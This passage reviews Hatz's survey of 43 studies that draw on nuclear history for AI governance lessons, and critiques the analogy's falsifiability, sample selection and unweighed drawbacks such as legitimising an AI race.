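Hatz defends the nuclear comparison without claiming that the two technologies are alike. She searched Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the wider web for English-language work, and followed up the references. She included studies that focused on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. She then sorted the remaining 43 studies by the problem they addressed.

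| Problem area | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|
| **Early development of a technology** | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so nobody should postpone AI safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve a long lead |
| **International security and strategy** | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and safety research can backfire by encouraging faster deployment |
| **International institutions and agreements** | Combine functions from several bodies instead of copying one |
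| **Domestic safety regulation** | Make developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level |

The work on domestic regulation is the most optimistic. It draws on the regulators of nuclear power plants rather than the IAEA, and a government can apply its lessons without a rival's agreement.

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even without close similarity. It gives analysts concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how AI competition differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and leads people to take a wider range of options seriously. For instance, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of an international monopoly over the most dangerous technology, partly because American officials seriously considered one in 1946.

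Afina and Lewis argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Hatz reports that most studies of an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits and that many reject copying any single institution, but she replies that a failed comparison can still teach something. That is true, but it mostly changes the question. It also makes the comparison almost impossible to discredit, because it counts as a success if a policy transfers and as a warning if it doesn't. Her 43 studies also can't show how experts as a whole regard the analogy, since her selection rules would probably have excluded a critic who dismissed it briefly.

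Hatz does answer critics who want to drop the comparison altogether, because several of its lessons are useful even if nobody founds an AI agency. But she does not weigh the drawbacks of using it. AI Frontiers warns that the analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of AI and takes effort away from more practical bodies, such as those that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Nuclear history can also make an AI race seem as respectable as restraint. Hatz's own examples of policies inspired by it include a government-led Manhattan Project for AI, which a US government commission recommended in 2024.
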